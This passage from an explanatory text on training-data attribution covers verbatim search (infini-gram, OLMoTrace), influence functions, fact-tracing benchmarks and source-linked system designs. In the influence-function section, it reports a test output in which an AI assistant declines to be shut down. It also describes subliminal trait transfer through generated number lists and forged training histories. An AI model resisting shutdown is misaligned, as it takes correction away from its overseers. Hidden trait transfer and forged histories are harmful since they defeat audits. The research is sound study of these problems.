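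*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) finds matching text with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. In the seven-word corpus "replace the seal and replace the bearing", for example, the positions are numbered from 0 to 6.

| Position | Text from that position on |
|---|---|
| 3 | and replace the bearing |
| 6 | bearing |
| 4 | replace the bearing |
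| 0 | replace the seal and replace the bearing |
| 2 | seal and replace the bearing |
| 5 | the bearing |
| 1 | the seal and replace the bearing |

The left column is the suffix array. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so "replace the" begins two neighbouring rows and therefore occurs twice. To find those rows, a program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, infini-gram counts a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average.

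The same list gives the longest match for a phrase that is not in the corpus. A search for "replace the seal within 30 days" ends where the phrase would belong, between the rows for positions 0 and 2. One of these two rows must share the longest beginning with the phrase. Here, the longest match is "replace the seal", in the row for position 0.

### From an answer to a list of documents

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* on this index. It works on OLMo, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI publishes with their training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, this data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training.

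1. From each token of the answer, find the longest span that occurs word for word in the training data. A span can't run past a full stop or line break, or start or end inside a word.
2. Drop every span that lies inside a longer one. The rest are the maximal spans.
3. Multiply together the corpus frequencies of each span's tokens, and keep the spans with the lowest products. The number kept is 5% of the answer's length in tokens.
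4. Fetch up to 10 documents for each span, picked at random if more contain it.
5. Merge overlapping spans and repeated documents, then rank the documents by a standard search-engine score for the words they share with the question and answer.

A low product in the third step means the span is long, contains rare words, or both. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but a judge model rated the top document relevant for 57% of answers, compared with 64% when they selected spans by this product. The whole search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

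SimpleTrace, an open reimplementation by Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, uses the same 5% rule, rounded up. For a 200-token answer, it keeps 10 spans with up to 10 documents each, or at most 100 documents before merging. For "Replace the seal on pump 14 within 30 days", which is about a dozen tokens long, it keeps one span. That span may well leave out "within 30 days" because those words are so common, even though their origin is what the engineer wants to know.

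OLMoTrace merges any spans that overlap, so a highlighted passage may not appear as a whole anywhere in the corpus. SimpleTrace merges overlapping spans only if the combined text is also in the corpus.

### What a match establishes

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

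If a phrase occurs in 5,000 documents, the reader sees 10 of them, chosen at random. There is no evidence that these 10 affected the model more than the other 4,990. Judging whether any single document affected the model requires methods that estimate influence.

The matching document may also be wrong. When OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in OLMo's training data and linked to the original web page. A user still has to open the page and decide whether to trust it.

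A matching document may also make a different claim from the output. For example, if a model outputs "the capital of Australia is Sydney", those words could match a page that reads "many people wrongly believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney", which contradicts the answer. With OLMoTrace's final settings, the judge model rated 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant and the rest off topic or too general.

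Short matches are weak evidence that a model reproduced its training text, because new human writing has them too. Liu and colleagues tested infini-gram on documents kept out of the Pile, a public collection of 360 billion tokens of text. At a typical point in these documents, the preceding six tokens already occurred somewhere in the Pile. Barmina and colleagues found that sentences absent from a model's training data still shared spans of 6.5 to 8 tokens with that data on average, and in one case 49. They therefore count only matches of at least 50 tokens as reproduction.

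Where a match falls in the answer also matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025 study of moral reasoning across languages) applied OLMoTrace's method to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's written reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which explains part of the difference, but someone trying to trace the decision would still have found almost no matching text.

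### Answers that leave no match

Searching the training text won't turn up a long verbatim match if the model rewords a fact from its training text, translates it, or combines facts from several documents. Barez and colleagues note that verbatim search works well for memorised facts but can't explain how a model combined its sources.

Small edits can hide the source of an output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, which rarely contained a renamed item. In longer snippets, each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) partly addresses this with a search over trillions of tokens that tolerates substituted, inserted and deleted words. It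 could connect "replace the seal" with "replace the worn seal", but it would presumably still miss a thorough rewrite.

*Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) tested whether text that a model generates with high confidence appears verbatim in its training data. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so low perplexity means high confidence. The researchers prompted Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the Pile, five times with each of 160 Wikipedia excerpts on genetics, nuclear physics, drugs and cryptography. They took every stretch of output in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9, cut it into overlapping six-token windows, and searched the Pile for each window.

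| Topic | Windows | Found in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 988 | 67% |
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 38% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 36% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 25% |
| All | 4,701 | 41% |

Only about 20% of the windows matched between 1 and 49 times, few enough for a person to read every source. Overall, 41% of the windows matched, which is no higher than the roughly half that the infini-gram test implies for new human writing, so high confidence is a poor sign of copying. The two samples covered different subjects, however.

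The percentage could be too high or too low. Pythia and the search index split text into tokens differently, so the search missed some windows that are in the Pile. On the other hand, the prompts came from the Pile, and 21% of the windows repeated part of the prompt.

### Predictions that follow the counts

Some predictions may come from the corpus without coming from any one document. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared models' predictions with simple counts. For a given context, the empirical next-token distribution is

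P(next token | context) = count(context followed by that token) / count(context),

where both counts are over the training data. A model with unlimited capacity that minimised its training loss perfectly would output exactly these fractions.

Izzo measured the gap by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If "within 30" continues with "days" 97% of the time and "minutes" 3% in the corpus, and a model gives those words probabilities of 95% and 5%, the distance is 0.02.

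The experiment used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and about 84,000 contexts from the Pile. Izzo balanced the sample by length and frequency, because most contexts of even 20 tokens occur only once. For 20% of the sample, the distance was at most 0.0056, which is almost perfect agreement. That share would be different for ordinary text, which isn't balanced this way.

The best fits were mostly code and templates. One of them, a question-and-answer layout, occurs 7.2 million times in the corpus. The counts explain the model's prediction there very well, but citing any one occurrence as the source would be arbitrary.

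Agreement was much worse in the rest of the sample. Many of the worst cases were contexts that occur once or twice, where the corpus contains one continuation and the model spreads its probability over many reasonable ones, as a useful model should. More surprisingly, the models also did badly on some contexts with over 10,000 occurrences, mainly those that many different tokens can follow. The method doesn't work for contexts absent from the corpus, which include most real questions, and it covers only one token at a time.

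### Text that models reproduce at length

Verbatim search works best on memorised text. Barmina and colleagues measured how often memorised text occurs by tracing 200,000 outputs from three models. They compared outputs prompted by everyday sentences with outputs prompted by the first 50 tokens of a training document, a deliberate attempt to extract the text that follows. The ranges below cover four combinations of model and corpus.

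| Prompt | Outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentence from a source similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| Opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% |

Outputs that matched training text from beginning to end were even rarer. When the prompt was either kind of sentence, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were whole matches of 50 tokens or more. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, 14 to 52 outputs in 10,000 were.

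The 41.4% comes from OLMo 3 32B, which often produced coding exercises when it had no prompt. Many of the other long matches were licences, web templates and old newspaper notices. Nobody needs to trace this text, and it usually occurs many times in the corpus, so the search finds the wording but can't identify which copy the model learned it from. Even when the prompt was the opening of a particular document, only 1.0–2.2% of outputs continued with its next 50 tokens. Most of the long matches came from other documents.

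When Comma, one of the three models, generated text without a prompt, 6.6% of its outputs contained a span of 50 or more tokens that occurs exactly once in its training data. A match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and it has only one candidate source, so it is about the strongest evidence of an output's origin that verbatim search can provide.

All three were base models, so the rates may be quite different for chat assistants. Barmina and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Aerni and colleagues, who found that up to 15% of chat models' output overlapped with a snapshot of the web. That study counted matches of 50 characters, only about ten words, so its figures aren't comparable with those for the base models.

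### Who can run the search

All of this requires the complete training data, which few developers publish. Most downloadable models come without it. Exceptions include the OLMo family, Pythia, Comma and DFM Decoder, a version of Comma with further training on Danish. Even with a public corpus, setting up the search takes a lot of storage and processor time. The index for OLMo 3's pretraining data takes up 52 terabytes, and Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build it.

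The software is a smaller obstacle. Liu and colleagues describe the core of OLMoTrace as open source, but Barmina and colleagues found only a wrapper for the search engine and had to rebuild the rest from the paper. Their version is about 19 times faster on verbatim text from OLMo 3's corpus.

A developer with a secret corpus could run the search internally and show users the results, but that would reveal pieces of the corpus, possibly including personal or copyrighted text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own tool.

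Outsiders can search public web text instead. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of it, including the Pile and three web crawls from early 2025, and put a free search page online. Their index compresses the text to 44% of its original size, whereas infini-gram's index is several times larger than the text. Searches are slower, however, and a long query can take 25 seconds.

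A match in this collection shows that the words were publicly available and makes it plausible that the model was trained on them, but the developer may have filtered that page out. A failed search is even weaker evidence that the words were absent from the training data, because the model may have learned them from a licensed book, a later web page or examples that the developer wrote for post-training. Membership inference does not require a corpus. It uses signals such as a model's loss on a text to guess whether that text was in the training data, but Barmina and colleagues note that researchers still dispute its reliability for language models.

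## Estimating which training data influenced an output

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples changed a model's output. Finding the same words on a page in the training data doesn't show that the page affected the model. Retraining the model without the page would test this, but doing so for every page in a large corpus is too expensive, so researchers try to predict the result from the finished model.

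### From retraining to a formula

The best-known method is the influence function, an idea from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. The method is easiest to understand in a model with a single weight.

Suppose the training data consists of the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the model is one number, θ, that should be close to all three. The loss on an example z is L(z, θ) = (θ − z)²/2. The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 5. Without the 9, the mean would be 3, so removing that example changes θ by −2.

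The influence function estimates this change without retraining. It gives the example a small extra weight ε in the average loss J and works out how the best θ moves. At the best θ the slope of the total loss is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε·∇L(z, θ) = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the slope of a loss with respect to each weight. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H·(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore

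dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes the curvature of the loss. Each of the N examples has a weight of 1/N in the average, so deleting one means setting ε to −1/N. The estimated change in θ is then (1/N)·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

For the data point 9, the gradient is θ − z = 5 − 9 = −4. The Hessian is 1 because the slope of J rises by 1 whenever θ rises by 1. The estimated change is therefore (1/3) × 1 × (−4) = −1.33, but the true change is −2.

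People usually want to know about an output, not about the weights. If f is the model's loss on that output, then deleting the example changes it by

change in f ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ).

The last factor is the training gradient. It points in the direction that increases the loss on the training example, and removing the example moves the weights that way. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move, which is farther where the average loss is nearly flat than where it curves steeply. The test gradient, ∇f, measures how much that movement changes the loss on the output. A positive result means that this loss would rise without the example, so the example helped to produce the output.

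Suppose the output is the number 6. Its loss is (5 − 6)²/2 = 0.5 and its gradient is −1, so the formula predicts that the loss will rise by (1/3) × (−1) × 1 × (−4) = 1.33. θ actually falls to 3, which raises the loss by 4, to 4.5. The estimate has the right sign but is only a third of the actual rise.

### Why the estimate is wrong

The estimate for the mean is wrong because it uses the curvature of the loss with the 9 still in the data. Deleting the 9 reduces the curvature from 1 to 2/3, and dividing −1.33 by 2/3 gives the true change, −2. This error shrinks as the dataset grows. For one number out of a million, the estimated change in the mean is wrong by one part in a million. If this were the only problem, influence functions would be almost exact for single documents in a large corpus, and poor only for large groups of documents.

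Deep networks cause worse problems because they violate the formula's assumptions that the loss has one lowest point and that training has reached it. A network's loss has many valleys and flat stretches, so the Hessian may have no inverse, or the loss may curve downward in some directions. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the slope is not zero.

The usual fix replaces the Hessian with a version that never has negative curvature and adds a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. For example, if the curvature in some direction is 0.001, a damping of 0.1 reduces the estimated movement in that direction about a hundredfold.

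Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the repaired formula approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model rather than retraining it. The adjustment makes the model do better or worse on one example, with a penalty for changing the weights or the outputs on other data. They call this the proximal Bregman response function. They expect it to miss important events in training, such as the formation of a complex circuit, because it describes small changes to an existing model.

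Influence estimates can also be wrong when several documents state the same fact. Removing any one of them may have no effect, so its correct score would be zero. A group's score is the sum of its members' scores, so the estimated effect of removing them all would also be zero, even though the model would lose the fact.

The Hessian is also far too large to compute, with 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. A common approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two small matrices, one for the signals that enter the layer and one for the error signals that come back through it. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two small ones have a million each. EK-FAC refines K-FAC by remeasuring the scale of the curvature in each direction. The methods that need the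 least computation ignore curvature and compare the two gradients directly.

Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC was about as accurate as a much slower standard method, and that both were more accurate than comparing gradients directly. They measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function because retraining would have taken too much computation. High accuracy on this measure therefore doesn't show that the scores predict the effects of retraining.

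### First results from large models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Theirs was the first study to do so with models this large. They scanned millions of 512-token sequences from the pretraining data.

In one test output, an AI assistant declined to be shut down, saying it would like to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences shared words with this output but little else, such as a news article about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Larger models seem to learn from texts with a similar theme, which a search for matching words would miss.

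No single document accounted for an output. A score of 1 means that one extra copy of a sequence would raise the output's log-probability by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, which correspond to a probability increase of about 10%, were rare. The paper plots the highest scores for eight outputs, and none exceeded 1. But on the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences still accounted for 12–52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output.

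Word order mattered more than the researchers expected. A training sequence had a significant influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. For a prompt about the first US president, "the first president was George Washington" could have a significant influence, but "George Washington was the first president" would have almost none, even though a fact-checker would accept either sentence as support.

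The study has other limits. It covered only pretrained models, while the shutdown response came from a larger model that had been trained further. The scores can therefore suggest how such a response became available to the assistant, but not why the assistant gave it. The researchers also searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and ignored the weights in the attention layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025), which extends the method to models with several training stages, found that ignoring attention in a very small model reduced an accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.

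### Passages that state a fact and passages that influence it

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, proposed the problem of fact tracing, which means finding the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested whether these examples are the passages that state the fact. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, and searched the whole corpus.

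The TrackStar method computes a gradient for each passage and divides each component by its typical size, so that a few weights with large gradients don't dominate. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature, and reduces the influence of whatever the test questions have in common, such as their template. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length. A passage's score is the dot product of its processed gradient with that of the question and answer. The processed gradients take up 87 terabytes, but the developer has to compute them only once.

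The researchers used 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is. For each fact, they collected the top ten passages from TrackStar and from two ordinary search methods, BM25 and Gecko. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with a query, and Gecko compares the meanings of texts. The researchers used an entailment model to check whether each passage stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

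| Method | Facts with a passage in the top ten that states them | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The passages TrackStar retrieved raised the probability about two and a half times as much as BM25's did, although they were much less likely to state the fact. A second test used 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. Sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90 points.

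Many of the influential passages supported a good guess. For a prompt about the Munich Symphony Orchestra coming from Germany, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For a prompt about the native language of a man with a Dutch name, it was a text that said he was born in Amsterdam. Overall, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer's name, and they may simply have made that name more likely in general. Some results were noise, such as a podcast page about comics that was the top passage for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit.

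Chang and colleagues also traced the model's 1,592 wrong answers. In 28.5% of these cases, TrackStar found a passage that stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were also correct, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, whom the dataset lists as a comedian. For the other errors, the influential passages mostly matched part of the question, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information. Tracing a hallucination, in the sense of a false output, is therefore unlikely to turn up a page that contains the error.

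The measure of influence somewhat favours TrackStar. A small training step on a passage changes the log-probability of an answer by roughly the dot product of the passage's and the answer's gradients, which is close to what TrackStar computes. But the measure and TrackStar's score are not equivalent, since training on passages chosen by a cruder dot product of gradients raised the answer's probability by only 0.04 points.

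A larger problem is that the test measures the effect of one more reading of a passage on a model that is already trained. If the corpus states a fact hundreds of times, another statement of it adds little, even though those statements taught the model the fact. Chang and colleagues suggest this saturation as one reason TrackStar found fewer passages that state the most common facts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that stating a fact and influencing the finished model are different properties, but weaker evidence about which passages originally taught the fact.

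The two properties came closer together as models grew and trained for longer, but even for the largest model, BM25 was still better at finding a passage that a reader could cite.

### Answers that a model has to work out

An answer such as "(7 − 4) × 7 = 21" may not appear anywhere in the training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied such answers in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 arithmetic or algebra questions.

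For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. Answers to the reasoning questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Individual documents also had much less influence on reasoning than on factual answers.

A document that influenced a model's answer to one question about the slope of a line usually influenced its answers to other slope questions with different numbers. But the answers to factual questions each depended on mostly different documents. When the researchers read the most influential documents for the slope questions, they repeatedly found a formula or code for calculating a slope. The models appear to have learned the procedure from many demonstrations of it.

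This limits how useful a trace is for checking an output. When the maintenance assistant compares a reading of 7.8 with a limit of 7, the influential training documents may be ones that compare numbers in general. They would help explain why the assistant can make the comparison, but an engineer checking the advice would learn nothing about pump 14 from them.

The evidence covers three simple mathematical tasks. The sampled documents are also a small part of the pretraining data, so a search of the whole corpus might find more of the factual answers. However, ranking the whole corpus for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining itself.

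### Tests in which the source is known

Chang and colleagues could not check whether the model had learned a fact from their passages, because it had been trained on the whole corpus at once. Two studies from late 2026 controlled what the model could learn from.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-4B on documents stating invented facts, such as that a function with a new name always returns the same value. Because the facts were invented, the model could only have learned them from those documents. The researchers varied the number of documents per fact and checked how many of these documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

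A method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each fact appeared in 50. With the same increase, EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient-based methods never found more than 35%. Adding documents that imitated the wording of the test question but concerned other functions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25, a word search, did well throughout because the invented names were unique.

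Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. The usual training loss for a token with probability p is −log p. A different one, the negative log-odds, is −log[p/(1 − p)]. Their gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss.

When a model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss, the negative log-probability, is a hundredth the size of the gradient of the token's log-odds. A document's score combines the gradients at all its tokens, so a word that states a well-learned fact contributes almost nothing, while words the model predicts badly contribute a lot. As a result, the text a model learned a fact from becomes harder to find as the model learns the fact better.

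The researchers switched to the log-odds loss and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. With both changes, the share of sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Changing only the loss moved one true source from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12. The experiments used one-token answers, and the number of tokens to score would be hard to tune in a real corpus, where nobody knows the true sources.

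In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) worked with real facts and trained their models from scratch. For each fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they identified the sentences that mention both names, or just one if that name was not too common. They trained one GPT-2-type model on the whole corpus and another without these sentences. If only the first model got the fact right, the removed sentences must have mattered.

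With a Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion tokens, removing the sentences lowered accuracy on facts with enough mentions surprisingly little, from 20.5% to 17.3%. The researchers could test attribution only on the 261 facts that the model trained with the sentences knew and the model trained without them did not. The models may have learned the other facts they answered correctly from general patterns, or from sentences that the filter missed. They may also have guessed some of them, since the test was multiple choice.

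For the 261 facts, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names. With K-FAC, the most consistent of the three methods tested, 19% mentioned both names and another 66% mentioned one. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. TrackStar uses the same step, and Chang and colleagues found it essential to good results.

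Attribution worked better for grammar than for facts. For sentences of the form "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top-ranked sentences had the same construction. For "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, but many of the other sentences were loosely relevant, as "The boy hurt his knee" would be. A sentence that counts as a miss in these tests may still have influenced the model, so the low figures for facts don't prove that the methods failed. But with figures this low, a reader can't assume that the model learned a fact from a highly ranked sentence.

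### When methods disagree

Swapping the test and training gradients in the influence function formula doesn't change the result, because the Hessian is symmetric. Researchers can therefore estimate influence by training the model a little on its own output and checking which training texts it then predicts better or worse. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They made one copy of the model more likely to produce an output and another copy less likely, and ranked the training texts by the difference in loss between the two copies.

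Berdoz and colleagues compared this method with others on a small model trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia. One training step on the ten texts each method ranked highest changed the probability of the output by 78% for the new method, 57% for BM25 and 9% for TrackStar. Ten random texts also changed it by 9%, so TrackStar did no better than chance. TrackStar had clearly won on a similar measure in 2024, but the settings differed. Berdoz and colleagues traced whole generated sentences instead of single facts, left out TrackStar's correction for shared templates, and counted decreases in probability as well as increases. They also averaged over only 25 outputs.

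These disagreements matter if money or blame depends on the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about the data. A publisher seeking payment and a developer trying to avoid it could each produce a favorable ranking from a published method.

### Random seeds

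The random choices in training depend on a number called the seed. Runs with different seeds produce different models, so the effect of removing a document has to be distinguished from the differences between runs.

Suppose that removing a document lowers the log-probability of an output by 0.01 on average, and that this log-probability varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. With n runs for each version of the data, the standard error of the difference is 0.1 × √(2/n). Reducing that error to half the effect would require 800 runs with the document and 800 without it. These numbers are invented, but judging by the scores in the 2023 study, most documents probably have effects this small or smaller.

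Sindlinger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mlodozeniec and colleagues showing that attributions are sensitive to randomness in training, and acknowledge that they used a single seed. Larger models may be more stable. Izzo found that the predictions of Pythia models trained with different seeds agreed more closely as the models grew. However, he did not compare attributions, and two models can give the same answer after learning it from different documents.

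Averaging over many training runs would give a more stable estimate, but it would measure a document's typical effect on models trained this way. Someone who asks about an output usually wants to know about the specific model that produced it.

### Training text that another model wrote

Developers now train models partly on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. An attribution method can correctly identify a synthetic text as influential, but tracing the text's own sources would require attribution on the model that generated it, whose training data may be secret.

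In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents and paraphrased the rules. A perfect method would trace Qwen's answer to one of these documents, but the document's wording came from Claude, and outsiders can't search Claude's training data to trace it further.

A model can also pick up a trait from generated text in which no reader would find it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then filtered out anything that was not a number and trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before the training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

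Searching the training data for words about owls could not find the source of that preference. An influence method might rank the number lists highly, but an auditor would see nothing in them to explain the ranking and could easily dismiss it as noise. The preference also came from the combined effect of thousands of lists, so each list would have a tiny score. To find the cause, the auditor would need to know which model generated the lists and what preference it had, and neither fact is in the training text.

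### Different data, same weights

All these methods start from a list of the training data and assume it is complete. If a developer leaves a book off the list, no method will rank it. The weights don't determine the data, so an auditor may not be able to detect the omission from them.

Different training data can produce the same model. For example, the numbers 1, 6 and 8 have the same mean as 2, 4 and 9, so a model that learns the mean ends with θ = 5 on either set. A record of how the weight changed at every training step would not show which set was used. When the model trains on all three numbers as a batch, the gradient is θ minus their mean, which is the same for both sets at every value of θ. Two developers who started from the same θ and used different sets would therefore produce identical records.

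In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Thudi, Jia and colleagues concluded that even a record of a neural network's weights throughout training can't formally prove that a document was absent from the training data. The update from a batch is an average over its examples, so another batch can produce nearly the same update. They swapped in such batches to construct alternative training histories that lead to almost the same weights, a technique known as data forging. A developer could use such a history to claim that the model had never trained on a particular document.

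The argument best supports the claim that weights alone cannot prove what a model was trained on, so an honest developer who wants to prove this needs other evidence. It is weaker as evidence that forgery is practical, because finding replacement batches for a real network is much harder than finding three numbers with a given mean, and a small mismatch at each step might expose the forgery.

### Rankings for debugging and data selection

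Researchers who defend attribution can accept most of these limits, because many uses don't require tracing a single output to its source. A developer who wants a better model needs to know which groups of documents to add, remove or inspect. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the field should judge attribution methods by how useful they are for pretraining decisions. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers already test attribution through uses such as data selection, partly because retraining language models is so expensive.

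The best evidence for this position comes from experiments that remove the highest-ranked documents and retrain. Ruis and colleagues did this with the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents chosen at random or by comparing gradients without accounting for curvature.

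Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on a benchmark of real facts and averaged the results over eight retraining runs with different seeds. The table shows how much accuracy fell after the largest removal. The corrected scores use the log-odds loss and, except for TRAK, the ten highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | Fall in accuracy with the original scores | With the corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
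| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| Direct comparison of gradients | 7% | 23% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

These results answer the objection about seeds for groups of documents, because removing many documents at once has a large enough effect to stand out from the differences between runs. They also show that a ranking can be useful even if many of its entries are wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues found the same contrast. In most of their tests, sentences with the relevant fact or construction scored higher on average than other sentences, although the top ten for a single fact were often poor.

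Suppose the developer of the maintenance assistant wants to stop it from inventing 30-day deadlines, and has trained it further on 50,000 maintenance notices. The developer could rank the notices by their influence on "within 30 days", remove the top thousand and repeat that last stage of training. If the assistant then invents fewer deadlines than a version retrained without a thousand random notices, the ranking was good enough. This test takes a few hours of computing time. Testing a ranking of the pretraining data the same way would mean training the whole model again, so a developer who suspects that the deadlines come from there has to rely on the ranking without testing it.

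## Models and tools built to carry their sources

An ordinary model has no record of what it learned from each training text, and influence estimates try to reconstruct that record afterwards. Developers can instead build systems that link each output to its source from the start. These links are strongest when the language model doesn't write the answer itself.

### Letting a database compute the answer

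In query generation, a language model translates a question into a database query, and the database computes the answer. If the maintenance assistant writes the query that compares the `readings` table with the `limits` table, the database returns only pump 14, with a complete trace and no invented deadline.

The model can still write the wrong query. Suppose it takes the limit from parametric memory:

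```
SELECT pump, 'replace seal'
FROM readings
WHERE vibration > 5
```

Pump 15 reads 5.6 mm/s, so the result now lists pumps 14 and 15, and the factory replaces a seal that is still good. The database can trace this result as completely as the correct one. But the trace contains no row from `limits`, and the words "replace seal" come from the query text, so an engineer reading it can see that the query never used the manual's rule.

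A query that wrongly leaves out a pump is harder to catch. If the model compares the readings only with the bearing limit of 9 mm/s, the result is empty. An empty result has no rows to trace, and it looks the same as a correct answer for a factory whose pumps are all in good order.

Some questions have no single correct translation into a query. An engineer might ask which pumps will soon need a new seal. Pump 15 is on the list if the model takes "soon" to mean within 2 mm/s of the limit, but not if it uses 1 mm/s. The engineer can at least see in the query which meaning the model chose.

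The guarantee covers only what the database returns. If the model rewrites the result as a sentence, it can add "within 30 days" again, so the software has to print the rows itself or insert them into a fixed template. The design also can't answer questions whose answers aren't in a table, such as why pump 14 vibrates.

### Copying quotations by software

For documents in prose, a developer can keep invented quotations from reaching the reader in two ways. The model can output a document's identifier and the positions where the quotation starts and ends, and a program then copies the text between them. Alternatively, the model can write the quotation itself, and a program rejects it unless the same words are in the document.

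Having a program copy quotations directly from source texts would prevent the invented quotations that LawDistrict counted in court filings. It would also prevent the invented cases if the program copied only from a collection of real opinions. It would not prevent misdescriptions of real cases, because a lawyer or a model can quote a case accurately and still misdescribe it.

A quotation can also mislead. Suppose the pump manual reads: "Replace the seal on any pump that vibrates at more than 7 mm/s. Pumps with a double seal may run at up to 9 mm/s." If pump 14 has a double seal and the model selects only the first sentence, the quotation is accurate but gives the engineer the wrong limit. Showing the whole paragraph is a simple remedy, though it won't help if the exception is in another chapter.

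The copying program records where every word came from, but not why the model picked that passage. The program is also less convenient for readers, who get a sentence from the manual and a row from the sensor table and have to compare 7.8 with 7 themselves.

### Answering only from vetted sources

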